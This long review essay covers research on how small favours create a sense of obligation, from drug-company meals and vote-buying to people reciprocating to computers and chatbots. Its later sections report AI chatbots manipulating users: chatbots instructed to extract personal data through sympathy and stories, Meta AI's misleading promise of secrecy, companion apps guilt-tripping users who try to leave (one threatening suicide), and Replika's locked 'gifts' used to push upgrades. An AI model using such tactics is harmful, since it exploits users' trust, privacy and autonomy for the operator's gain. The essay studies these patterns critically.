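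*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of payments on prescribing. Conflict-of-interest policies at some academic medical centres also affect how much companies pay doctors who work elsewhere. The study uses the resulting differences in payments, which plausibly have nothing to do with how much the doctors already liked the drug. An early working paper from the project, described in Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn't Accept That Sandwich*, covered 15,000 cardiologists and estimated that meals from a company raised prescriptions of its branded statin by 73%.

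The published study also found that companies target doctors who respond strongly to payments. Meals therefore likely affect the doctors who receive them more than they would affect doctors chosen at random.

Doctors seem more willing to see the influence of gifts in other doctors than in themselves. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) cites a 2001 survey in which 39% of medical residents thought gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought they affected other physicians. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a doctor who is immune to gifts can correctly believe that some colleagues are not. But the gap is a reason not to rely on recipients' own accounts of whether a gift influenced them.

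### When someone else pays

When a free lunch influences what a doctor prescribes, the cost falls mainly on patients and insurers. The same problem arises whenever someone accepts a gift while making a decision on another person's behalf. In the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), Klaus Schmidt recalls arguments he had when he was young with his father, who worked for a company that sold agricultural chemicals. The company used to invite buyers, who chose fertilisers and pesticides for farmers, to the Cologne carnival and pay for their hotel and entertainment.

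Malmendier and Schmidt designed a laboratory experiment to test whether a gift alone can distort a decision made on someone else's behalf. One student, the decision maker, chose between two producers' products for another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. The decision maker earned 20 tokens whichever product they chose, and the producer of the chosen product earned 16. Before the choice, one producer received an extra token and could either keep it or give it to the decision maker, who would then receive two tokens.

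The design ruled out other motives. The producers decided about the gift before they knew how good their products were, so the gift carried no information about quality. They never learned which product the decision maker chose. The computer also matched the students anonymously with new partners after every round, which left no reason to hope for future gifts.

When gifts were impossible, decision makers almost always picked the product that was better for the client, and chose the potential giver's product 34% of the time. That rose to 68% when the producer gave them a gift. Even when the giver's product was so much worse that no client wanted it, decision makers chose it 49% of the time. A producer with the better product made the sale 92% of the time when gifts were impossible, but only 56% of the time after withholding a gift.

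In another version, the decision makers had no client and kept the lottery payoffs themselves. The gift still helped the giver when the products were similar. But when the giver's product was much worse, fewer than 5% chose it. People were far more willing to return the favour at a client's expense than at their own.

Nearly all the decision makers strongly agreed that the producer had passed on the gift to influence them. On average they estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64% of the time, which was almost exactly right, though they thought other decision makers had done worse. They returned the favour even though, unlike most participants in the experiments on small favours, they recognised the tactic.

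Their explanations again suggest that a sense of obligation only partly explains the gift's influence. Among those who admitted that the gift had strongly influenced them, two-thirds strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, but only a fifth strongly agreed that they had felt obliged to buy. These fractions come from very few people. The main gift condition included 480 decisions over 20 rounds, so it had 24 decision makers.

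Malmendier and Schmidt then tested two common remedies, disclosure and limits on gift size. Telling the client whether the producer had given a gift and which product the decision maker had chosen barely changed the decisions. When the gift was three times as large, decision makers favoured the giver in 50% of cases instead of 68%. The researchers' explanation is that people expect a producer to pass on a gift that is worth more to the recipient, and reward kindness less when they expect it. If so, limits on the value of gifts may fail to stop the influence. California, for example, limits the gifts local elected officials can accept from a single source to $420 a year, according to the American Economic Association. The final version of the study, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), likewise concludes that disclosure and size limits may be ineffective.

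### Votes

Political parties in many countries give voters money, food or medicine before an election. Finan and Schechter (2011), in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, cite surveys in which a third of Thai households reported such offers in 1996, as did 24% of registered voters in Nicaragua in 2008. When the ballot is secret, a party cannot check whether the recipients voted for it. Finan and Schechter propose that parties therefore choose people who will feel obliged to vote for them in return.

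Finan and Schechter tested the idea in rural Paraguay, where parties hire respected villagers as middlemen. In a 2002 game, one villager could send money to another, the researchers tripled it, and the second villager decided how much to return. Finan and Schechter measured reciprocity by how much larger a share the second villager returned after a generous transfer than after a stingy one. They then compared 140 people's scores with what those people said about the 2006 municipal elections.

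Of the villagers surveyed, 26% said a party had offered them something, worth $48 on average, at a time when a day's farm work paid three or four dollars. People whose reciprocity score was one standard deviation higher were about 44% more likely to report an offer. The link held after adjusting for wealth, education, party loyalty and social connections, and it also appeared in the middlemen's accounts of who had received offers.

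This is decent evidence that parties aim their gifts at people who return favours, but not that the gifts win votes. Finan and Schechter had voting data on only 22 people who had accepted something, and the more reciprocal among them were more likely to say they had voted for the party that gave it. The parties might also have been paying existing supporters to turn out, or maintaining a long-term relationship.

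It is also unclear how the middlemen could tell who was reciprocal. They knew their neighbours well, and could name a villager's spouse 84% of the time. But their guesses about how much each person would give away in a sharing game correlated only 0.08 with what people gave.

Some opponents of vote-buying have tried to weaken voters' sense of debt directly. Finan and Schechter mention a senior Buddhist monk in Thailand who said it was not wrong to accept one candidate's money and then vote for a rival. They also cite a campaign that reduced the influence of the money by urging voters to follow their conscience, possibly because it broke the norm of reciprocity.

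### Flowers and cigarettes

The most famous gift in the literature on persuasion is the flower that members of the Hare Krishna religious movement pressed on travellers in American airports in the 1970s. They refused to take it back, then asked for a donation. This is a clear case of reciprocity pressure, because travellers were left with a gift they had not wanted and could not return. It is much weaker evidence of how well the method worked, since measuring the flower's effect would require a comparison with travellers whom the same people had approached without one.

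The effect of gifts is also hard to isolate in wartime propaganda. During the Second World War, American submarines supplying guerrillas in the Japanese-occupied Philippines carried cigarettes, chewing gum and matchbooks printed with General Douglas MacArthur's promise, "I shall return". The implied request was to stay loyal and wait for him. Many Filipinos did resist the occupation, but they had many other reasons to, and the weapons delivered by the same submarines probably mattered more than these small gifts.

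### Common features and ways to detect them

Most of these gifts were unsolicited and cheap for the giver, and the request came in the same envelope, at the same table or in the same conversation. They were also hard to refuse. Falk's postcards were already in the house when people read the letter, and Malmendier and Schmidt's decision makers could not turn down the tokens.

Vote-buying in Paraguay is a partial exception. The sums were large by local standards, and one politician complained that families asked for favours as soon as he visited them. A search for unrequested gifts would miss the favours that families asked for.

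The research on doctors suggests keeping a register of all gifts, including small ones, and matching it with what the recipients later do. A register that left out anything under $20 would have missed most of the meals in DeJong's study. Healio's *Receipt of pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meal associated with increased prescription rate* (2016) reported that the researchers argued the United States should keep monitoring small payments and meals, and that Europe's transparency scheme should include them. An AI system's conversation logs could serve as a similar register of favours and requests, though they would not include purchases made elsewhere.

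With such a register, an investigator can compare people who received no gifts, one gift or several. If compliance rises steadily with the number of gifts, that is a warning sign, but it is convincing only if the giver didn't use its own judgement to decide who received what. Falk's experiment met this condition by assigning gifts at random. If compliance doesn't rise, that doesn't prove the gifts are harmless, because the larger gift in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment had less effect than the small one. If a rule change stops the gifts for reasons unrelated to the recipients, and their behaviour then changes, the gifts were probably influencing it.

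Who receives the gifts can also reveal what a giver wants, even when there is no good measure of the gifts' effect. Drug companies and Paraguayan parties both concentrated on people likely to respond. A business that offered discounts mainly to customers who tend to return favours would be suspect for the same reason.

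## Whether people return favours to computers

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people returned favours to desktop computers in an experiment. They had less obvious reason to do so than with a shop, a charity or a drug company, which has people behind it who might deserve something in return for a gift. Later studies give reasons to expect a weaker effect from chatbots, but none of them tested a current chatbot that does someone a favour and then asks for something.

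### Helping the same computer or a different one

Fogg and Nass, both at Stanford University, randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. In the first task, each person needed information, and a computer appeared to search the web for it. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In a second, seemingly unrelated task, people could compare colours on a screen for as long as they liked, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human perception. Half of them used the computer that had run their search, and half used a different but identical one.

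People who had received useful results did 11.0 comparisons on average if they stayed with the same computer and 5.9 if they moved to a different one. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds versus 60) and reported feeling happier.

Both groups had received equally good help, so the gap can't be due to a good mood from useful results or to general goodwill towards the researchers. The second computer was the same kind of control as the Coke from the experimenter in Regan's study. Half of those with mediocre results also moved to another machine, and the effect of moving depended on how good the help had been, so being put off by the interruption probably doesn't explain the gap.

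The comparison does not show why people worked harder for the helpful computer. They may have felt indebted to it, liked it, or thought that a machine that searched well would make good use of their answers.

Poor help had the opposite effect. People who had received mediocre results made more mistakes and felt less happy if they stayed with the same computer than if they moved to another. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation, though they gave no figures for how many comparisons these people did or how long they spent. They suggested that designers could avoid retaliation by using a different agent for the next task. They also suggested that a system might benefit from reciprocity without doing extra work, because its designers could frame what it already did as a favour.

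The statistics warrant some caution. The short conference paper reports no standard deviations, and its test statistic for the main result implies that two groups of about 19 people differed by nearly five standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The claim that helped users did better work is also doubtful. Fogg and Nass measured quality by the number of correct answers, 4.47 against 3.19, but people who attempt more comparisons will usually get more right. If those figures cover all the comparisons, the group that stayed got 41% right and the group that moved got 54%.

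### The theory behind the experiment

The experiment was part of a research programme that produced the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that the human brain evolved in a world where only people behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that behaves socially as if it were a person. They can remind themselves that they are dealing with a machine, but this takes effort, and they tend not to do it when tired or distracted. Reeves and Nass based the argument on 35 studies, including some on computers that flatter their users, and said it held for every group they had tested, from children to technology experts.

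If the theory is right, people could return a chatbot's favour while sincerely denying that they owed it anything. Asking users whether they feel indebted would then miss the effect, which would show only in their behaviour. The theory is also hard to refute, since people's denials don't count as evidence against it.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of the reciprocity experiment with psychology students at the University of Utah. The students imagined they had survived a plane crash in the desert and ranked seven items from the wreckage by importance. A helpful computer appeared to search a large database for 22 seconds, then gave relevant facts, for example that a flashlight is also a useful signal at night. An unhelpful computer searched for two seconds and gave trivia about the early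 sales of flashlights. The computer then asked each student to rank colours by brightness, as many times as they wished.

Gerritsen and colleagues found that the helpful computer did not get significantly more rankings than the unhelpful one. They thought their design might have missed the effect, or that students who had grown up with computers no longer responded as people had in 1997. They also noted that participants in Fogg's original work had not explicitly reported feeling indebted to the computer.

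This is weak evidence against reciprocity. The 54 students analysed did 10.9 rankings on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so chance could easily produce a gap of five between the two groups, about the size of the original effect. The researchers also excluded seven students who did far more rankings than the rest. And nobody switched computers, so the experiment lacked the comparison that made the original persuasive.

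A 1994 experiment tested politeness to computers rather than reciprocity. A computer tutored people and then praised its own performance. People rated it higher when they answered questions about it on the same computer (5.6 on average) than on an identical one next door (4.5), much as people are kinder about someone's work to their face. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts, with 132 people instead of the 20 in the original comparison. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers.

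Heyselaar concluded that people respond socially to machines only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly typed documents and emails, and a computer that talked about its own performance was a novelty. Heyselaar cites successful experiments with then-new technology, including Schneider's *How Users Reciprocate to Alexa* (2020), which studied reciprocity with Amazon's voice assistant.

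If novelty is the explanation, the failure with desktop computers is weak evidence of how people respond to chatbots now, but their response will probably fade. Heyselaar points to a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and, with each conversation, rated it as less likeable and their relationship with it as less intimate.

Heyselaar also suggests a simpler explanation. People now expect computers to share data over the internet, so participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the first would receive what they wrote on the second. The same problem would affect a reciprocity experiment with chatbots, because two chat windows may run the same model. A user might reasonably regard them as one assistant or as two that share no information.

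### Cooperating less with machines

Economists use games played for real money to study cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People often cooperate less in such games when they know their partner is a machine, a pattern known as the machine penalty.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that people cooperate less with an AI partner than with a human and feel less guilty about exploiting it. Distrust doesn't seem to be the cause, because they expect the AI to cooperate as much as a human would. Since some people return favours to avoid guilt, reciprocity pressure may work less well when it comes from a chatbot.

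People also seem to think less about intentions when their partner is a machine. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes brain-imaging studies of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. A region linked to working out other people's beliefs and intentions was active when participants played against humans but not against computers. A recipient who doesn't wonder why the giver was kind has less reason to feel grateful, but also less reason to suspect a tactic. The computer partners in these studies were much simpler than today's chatbots, which can state their supposed intentions.

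People cooperate less with computers than with other humans, and the gap is clearest when they play a game once and cannot talk to their partner. *Playing Against the Machine* describes a 2018 study in which a few pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and computers, bringing it close to the level between two humans. The gap might be smaller in ordinary chatbot conversations, which are long and consist entirely of talk.

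### Who benefits from the return favour

Users often can't tell who, if anyone, profits when they do what a chatbot asks. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people that tested how much this matters. The machine in the experiment was an algorithm trained to imitate human players, not a language model.

In one game, the first player could either take a payment that was good for itself and bad for the participant, or let the participant choose between two other ways of dividing the money, both better for the participant. Giving up the payment was therefore a favour, which the participant could return by choosing the more generous division. In a second game, there was no such first move, and participants only divided money. The researchers told participants different things about who would receive the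 other player's earnings.

| Other player | Who received its earnings | Generous choices across both games |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

These percentages mix reciprocity with general generosity, so von Schenk and colleagues used a model to separate the two. In the model, a player's satisfaction is (1 − *w*) times their own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff, where *w* is the weight they give to the other player's payoff. They measured reciprocity by how much *w* rises after a favour. It rose by 0.13 with a human partner, and by a similar amount with a machine whose earnings went to a person. When no person received the machine's earnings, or when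 participants were not told whether anyone did, the rise was roughly zero.

Participants who keep the money may still feel grateful to a machine that has helped them. If nobody receives the money, a generous choice costs the participant money and benefits no one, so even a grateful person has good reason to keep it.

The players who were not told who benefited are the closest to ordinary chatbot users. Afterwards, 42% of them said they believed nobody received the machine's earnings. Only 18% of another 150 people, who read the same instructions but did not play, believed this. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the players chose the belief that best excused keeping the money.

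This complicates the case for being open about a chatbot's motives. Telling users that a shop profits from the members' club should make them trust the recommendation less, but it also gives them someone to return the favour to. However, the beneficiaries in the experiment were individuals, and people may feel less generous towards a company.

### Generous language models and mixed groups

The best evidence on language models comes from *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,152 students in China. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before the round. Some played with other people and some with agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers gave each agent a persona they called cooperative, selfish or fair.

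The cooperative agents cooperated almost all the time and kept their promises. Participants who knew they were playing with machines rated these agents as more likeable and trustworthy than other participants rated their human partners, but cooperated with them significantly less. The fair agents put their own interests slightly ahead of their partner's and occasionally broke a promise. They received about as much cooperation as humans did.

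An assistant that helps everyone, whatever they do in return, resembles the cooperative agent. Users may like it and still see no need to repay it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents did better because people expect kindness to be conditional, though their evidence for this explanation is correlational. Because partners changed constantly, nobody could repay a particular agent for an earlier favour, so the study shows how people treat a generous type of machine but doesn't directly test whether they return a favour from one.

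Another 2026 study, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, found no machine penalty. The researchers assigned 236 people to groups of three humans and one simple bot. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Some groups believed the bot was a fourth human, while others knew it was an AI.

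People contributed more after rounds in which the rest of the group had contributed more, whichever label the bot had. Any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than five tokens. The bot's own behaviour made no significant difference either, even when it contributed nothing, but participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell what the bot had done. Mutzner and colleagues call their result "bounded" for this reason. In a conversation with a chatbot, by contrast, the user knows who offered the discount code, and there are no other people to be fair to.

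A machine can also influence people without creating a sense of debt. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes how a machine responds to someone's behaviour from whether that person sees the response as creating a social obligation. A player might cooperate with a bot only because it rewards cooperation. Likewise, a user who agrees to a chatbot's request after it does them a favour may only be hoping for more favours.

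### Feeling indebted to an AI system

People may like asking a machine for help partly because they don't feel they owe it anything afterwards. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that people who use language models for work tasks become less inclined to ask colleagues for help. They may want to avoid owing anyone a favour, or they may simply find the model quicker. Researchers have only begun to measure indebtedness to AI directly, and most of the evidence concerns related feelings.

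*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared help from an AI system with help from a colleague. Participants found the AI's help more threatening to their self-image, even when they had asked for it. Between people, the norm of reciprocity usually softens this threat, perhaps because someone who can return help later doesn't have to feel inferior. The study's explanation is that the norm does not extend to AI in the same way. This is inferred from how threatened people felt, which could have other causes, such as the fear that a machine could do their job.

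People also value kind words less when they think a machine wrote them. In experiments described in Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, more than 6,000 people received emotional support written by AI. Those who thought a human had written it had more positive feelings and rated it as more empathetic. If gratitude follows the same pattern, people should feel less grateful for a favour from a chatbot than for the same favour from a person.

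Exchanging personal details seems to work better with computers. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes a study in which people revealed more about themselves when an AI revealed more supposedly personal details. But in a follow-up analysis of 334 people, those who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, whether or not they were right.

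It is unclear whether a more humanlike chatbot would create a stronger sense of debt. Wang and colleagues report that giving machines faces or emotional expressions had little effect on cooperation in earlier studies. Conversation seems to matter more than these features.

An assistant's memory might matter too, because it gives the user a reason to see today's assistant as the one that helped last week. In the 1997 experiment, people did the extra work only for the machine that had helped them. But none of these experiments compared a chatbot that remembered its users with one that didn't, and the three-week study suggests that familiarity can also make people like a chatbot less.

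### How strong an effect to expect

In the larger experiments on people, receiving a small favour from another person had a correlation of about 0.2 with complying with that person's request. No study has measured the correlation for a current chatbot that the user knows to be a machine. A reasonable guess is about 0.1, though anything from zero to 0.2 is plausible. A correlation of 0.1 would mean, for example, that a favour raised the share of users who agreed to a request from 45% to 55%.

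The main reasons to estimate a smaller effect for computers than for people are the machine penalty and the weaker feelings that people report towards AI. The main reasons to keep the estimate above zero are the 1997 result and the finding that people reciprocate to a machine when a person benefits. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 800 people, but the two direct tests with desktop computers had 76 and 54. It is therefore unsurprising that their results disagree, and both could have missed a small effect.

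The effect probably also varies a lot between users. Von Schenk and colleagues classified 73% of participants with human partners as people who return kindness and dislike being ahead. That share fell to between 52% and 58% when a machine played on a person's behalf. When nobody received the machine's earnings, the largest group, 55% of participants, preferred to stay ahead of their partner and showed no sign of returning favours.

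The request itself may change how people see the beneficiary. When von Schenk and colleagues asked Replika, a companion chatbot, whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged them to and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided making a recommendation and said the payments did not benefit it personally. In the experiment, strangers did not return favours to a machine that kept its own earnings, but people who have spent months talking to a companion chatbot may feel differently.

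## Favours from AI systems before a request

Many chatbots already give users something and then ask for something in return. Researchers have collected many examples from real products, but few have counted how often this happens, and fewer have tested whether the favour makes users more likely to comply.

The longest list comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) describe 37 dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. They mention reciprocity norms as one feature of human psychology that such designs exploit. None of the 37 patterns is specifically about reciprocity, but at least eight involve giving or promising the user something.

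Joshi and colleagues started from existing lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and then looked for examples. They found no chatbot examples of some patterns, and they warn that the replies to their test prompts may not be reproducible. Their report is therefore a good guide to what chatbots could do, but it does not measure how often they do it.

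| What the chatbot gives | What it asks for | Who gains most | Evidence from products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra help, or an offer of it | Personal details or another message | The operator, and often the user | Chat logs and screenshots from ChatGPT and Claude |
| A discount or "exception" | A purchase | The seller | None; simulations only |
| A confidence, or a promise to keep one | Personal information | The operator | Chat logs and screenshots |
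| A virtual gift or reward | Daily visits or a paid upgrade | The operator | Examples from Replika |
| The promise of a treat | A longer conversation | The operator | An audit of companion apps and a screenshot from ChatGPT |

### Extra help and follow-up offers

General-purpose chatbots often end an answer by offering to do more. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes a loop in which the chatbot praises the user's request, answers it, and then asks a question or suggests a next step. The evidence includes the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. The offers included help with planning a holiday and more ways to cook potatoes.

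Hiniker and colleagues think such offers exploit social reciprocity and people's habit of keeping a conversation going. They did not test this explanation, and a user who accepts another potato recipe may just want the recipe. The favour in this sequence is the answer the user already has, and the request is for another message. The offer becomes a favour only when the chatbot carries it out.

Longer conversations can earn the operator money through advertising or by using up the user's free allowance. According to Joshi and colleagues, ChatGPT counts down the messages a user has left with its better model and then suggests a paid plan.

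In other follow-ups, the AI system asks for information. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, both then asked for the room's dimensions, the user's existing furniture and the budget. In another test, ChatGPT answered questions about understanding lab results, then invited the user to share the report. Joshi and colleagues call the second pattern "Safety Blackmail" because the request comes when the user may be worried.

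That name seems too harsh for the example. ChatGPT suggested leaving out the user's name and ID number, and nobody can interpret a lab report without seeing it. The room's dimensions are just as relevant to choosing a sofa. Both cases resemble the shopping assistant that asks for a phone number because the courier needs one. A request for details that wouldn't improve the answer would be better evidence of manipulation.

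### Discounts and exceptions

Discounts are the most familiar favour in selling, but there is the least evidence that chatbots use them to create a sense of debt. Joshi and colleagues mention "last minute deals" as a sales tactic that chatbots might adopt, but give no example. If the chatbot quotes a higher price first, the discount is also a concession, which may work differently from a simple favour.

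Research on covert selling has mostly used invented conversations. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) had a language model write 630 conversations between a chatbot and a customer. In some the customer asked for a recommendation, in others the chatbot inserted one unasked, and in the rest it recommended nothing. For 330 of the conversations, the prompt also named one of eleven tactics from research on salespeople. The tactics closest to a favour are exchange (offering something in return for a purchase) and ingratiation, which includes praise.

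If Deol and colleagues spread the tactics evenly, only about ten conversations combined exchange with an unrequested recommendation. They then tested whether software could tell the three types of conversation apart, and GPT-4, given one example of each, was right 86% of the time. This shows that a model can often detect an unrequested sales pitch, but not that it can detect a favour used to support one. The conversations also don't show how often real shops' chatbots behave this way.

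If an assistant tells every customer that their discount is a special exception, the claim is false even though the discount is real. A single transcript would not reveal this, but the operator's records could.

### Confidences

Between people, telling someone a secret is a favour because it involves trust and some risk. A chatbot takes no such risk, and the experiences it describes are usually fictional. By Gouldner's criteria, its disclosures create almost no debt, yet people may still confide in it in return.

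*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which people revealed more about themselves after a machine had shared something about itself. One, from 2000, used a computer, and the other, from 2020, used a chatbot that predates today's language models. Later work found that the benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. A sense of debt could explain these results, but so could imitation, since a chatbot that describes its bad week in detail also signals that detailed answers are welcome.

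Current chatbots make such disclosures too. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT told one user it wished it could reach through the screen and hug them. When another participant asked Claude for an essay, it added an acknowledgements section she had not requested, thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love and began a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Claude had asked her for nothing, so this was not a favour followed by a request, but it shows how much meaning a user can find in a small addition.

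A chatbot can also offer to keep a user's secrets as a favour. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". The promise was misleading, because the chatbot cannot guarantee secrecy when company staff may read chat logs. The company also gains the information. But the researchers raised the subject themselves, so the example doesn't show that Meta AI uses such promises to start people talking.

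### An experiment with data-gathering chatbots

In the most relevant experiment on language models, researchers gave chatbots the explicit goal of collecting personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each combining one of three open models with one of four system prompts. The models were two versions of Llama 3 and a small Mistral model, all much weaker than the best current ones. They refused to ask for personal information until the researchers told them to play a role such as a detective.

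Participants could talk about anything. They knew the study was about their experience with the chatbot, but learned its full purpose only afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories ranging from names and hobbies to health and income. On a sample of 60 conversations, its results closely matched a human coder's.

| Strategy | Instructions to the chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk |
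|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Almost none | Lower |
| Direct | Ask for personal information at every turn | Most | Higher |
| User-benefits | Help with the user's request, then ask | Most | Higher |
| Reciprocal | Help, offer sympathy and relatable stories, then ask | In between | Lower |

The reciprocal chatbots also validated people's feelings, avoided judging them and promised confidentiality. Their stories were supposed to come from other people's experiences, so they were not quite self-disclosure.

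Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity "the clear winner", although the direct and user-benefits chatbots both obtained significantly more information than the reciprocal ones. The reciprocal chatbots did better on the other measures. People considered them less of a privacy risk than the other two data-gathering types, and trusted them about as much as the benign chatbots.

People were also less likely to lie to the reciprocal chatbots. The researchers compared what some participants told the chatbots with their profiles on the recruitment site, and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 came from the direct and user-benefits groups, four from the reciprocal group and three from the benign group. The count of personal details presumably included false ones, so the reciprocal chatbots' shortfall in true information may be smaller than it appears.

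The user-benefits chatbots are the best comparison for judging what reciprocity added, because they and the reciprocal chatbots both helped users before asking and asked about equally often. Adding sympathy and stories reduced how much people disclosed, although reciprocity pressure should increase it. The benign chatbots are a poor comparison because they rarely asked for anything. People told the reciprocal chatbots more than the benign ones, but perhaps mostly because the reciprocal ones asked more questions.

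The experiment also provides little evidence that helping first makes people disclose more. People disclosed no more to the user-benefits chatbots than to the direct ones. However, the direct chatbots also helped before asking in 54% of their conversations, although they had not been instructed to, so the two groups were more alike than the researchers had intended. Users had also asked for the help, so they may have seen it as the chatbot's job rather than a favour.

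Participants' comments suggest that comfort explains the reciprocal chatbots' advantages better than a sense of debt does. People expressed discomfort with the questions in 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefits chatbots, but in none with reciprocal ones. One person felt "interrogated" by a direct chatbot. The reciprocal chatbots kept their questions closer to what the person was discussing, which alone could have made them seem less intrusive. A few people found the relatable stories fake or unnecessary.

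Zhan and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt they owed the chatbot anything. They measured each person's general tendency to reciprocate and used the scores to check that the groups were similar. Testing whether people with higher scores told the reciprocal chatbots more would be a better way to detect a sense of debt.

Asking in conversation affected disclosure much more than the choice of strategy did. In a separate test, only 24% of people disclosed anything on a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the data-gathering chatbots. An operator that wants personal information may therefore not need favours, though the reciprocal approach could help it avoid complaints and false answers.

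### Gifts in companion apps

Companion apps, which offer simulated friendship or romance, come closest to giving users presents. Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for their companion or furniture for its room. Joshi and colleagues class this as gamification. Users have to log in to get the reward, so it is more like a wage than a favour.

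The gift may also turn out to cost money. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user could not open. The chatbot then said that perhaps they would upgrade to the paid version together someday. The gift was clearly linked to a purchase, but because the user never received the gift, curiosity or disappointment seems a more likely reason to pay than gratitude. The complaint also doesn't show how many users received such pictures or how many upgraded.

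In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps by following a script that included buying in-app currency and a subscription. All five contained substantial dark patterns aimed at raising engagement or revenue, but their reliance on rewards varied. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, while Nomi had no games, levels or shops. A companion app evidently does not need virtual gifts. Comparing users of apps with and without them would be informative, though the apps differ in many other ways.

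In these apps, users are often the ones giving. Hiniker and colleagues point out that an operator can profit by selling virtual gifts, clothes and homes that users buy for their chatbots. Some chatbots in the paper's chat logs also asked users to earn them money through chores, or to move to a nearer school.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The interviews probably overlap with those Hiniker and colleagues used, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

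A user who has received months of emotional support might see a plea for care as a fair request in return. That favour-then-request sequence would span months, so checking conversations one at a time would miss it. But the researchers attribute the appeal of such pleas to empathy and a desire for meaningful relationships, and a person can feel sorry for a chatbot without feeling indebted to it. One participant felt bad about regenerating a clingy message because it seemed like ignoring what the companion had said.

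### Promises of something more

A chatbot can also try to keep people talking by hinting at something it has not yet revealed. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply that ended with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Companion apps do something similar when users try to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens. A language model played the user on six real apps, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

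Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. On the other five apps, 37.4% of farewells received a manipulative reply, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In most of these replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that leaving would hurt it, or pressed for an answer. Only 15.5% of the manipulative replies offered the user something to stay for, such as a new selfie. These made up 58 of the 1,000 farewells on those five apps, or about 6%.

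De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion based on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

On average, people who received the polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, the most effective of the five tactics, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them not to leave and claimed it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

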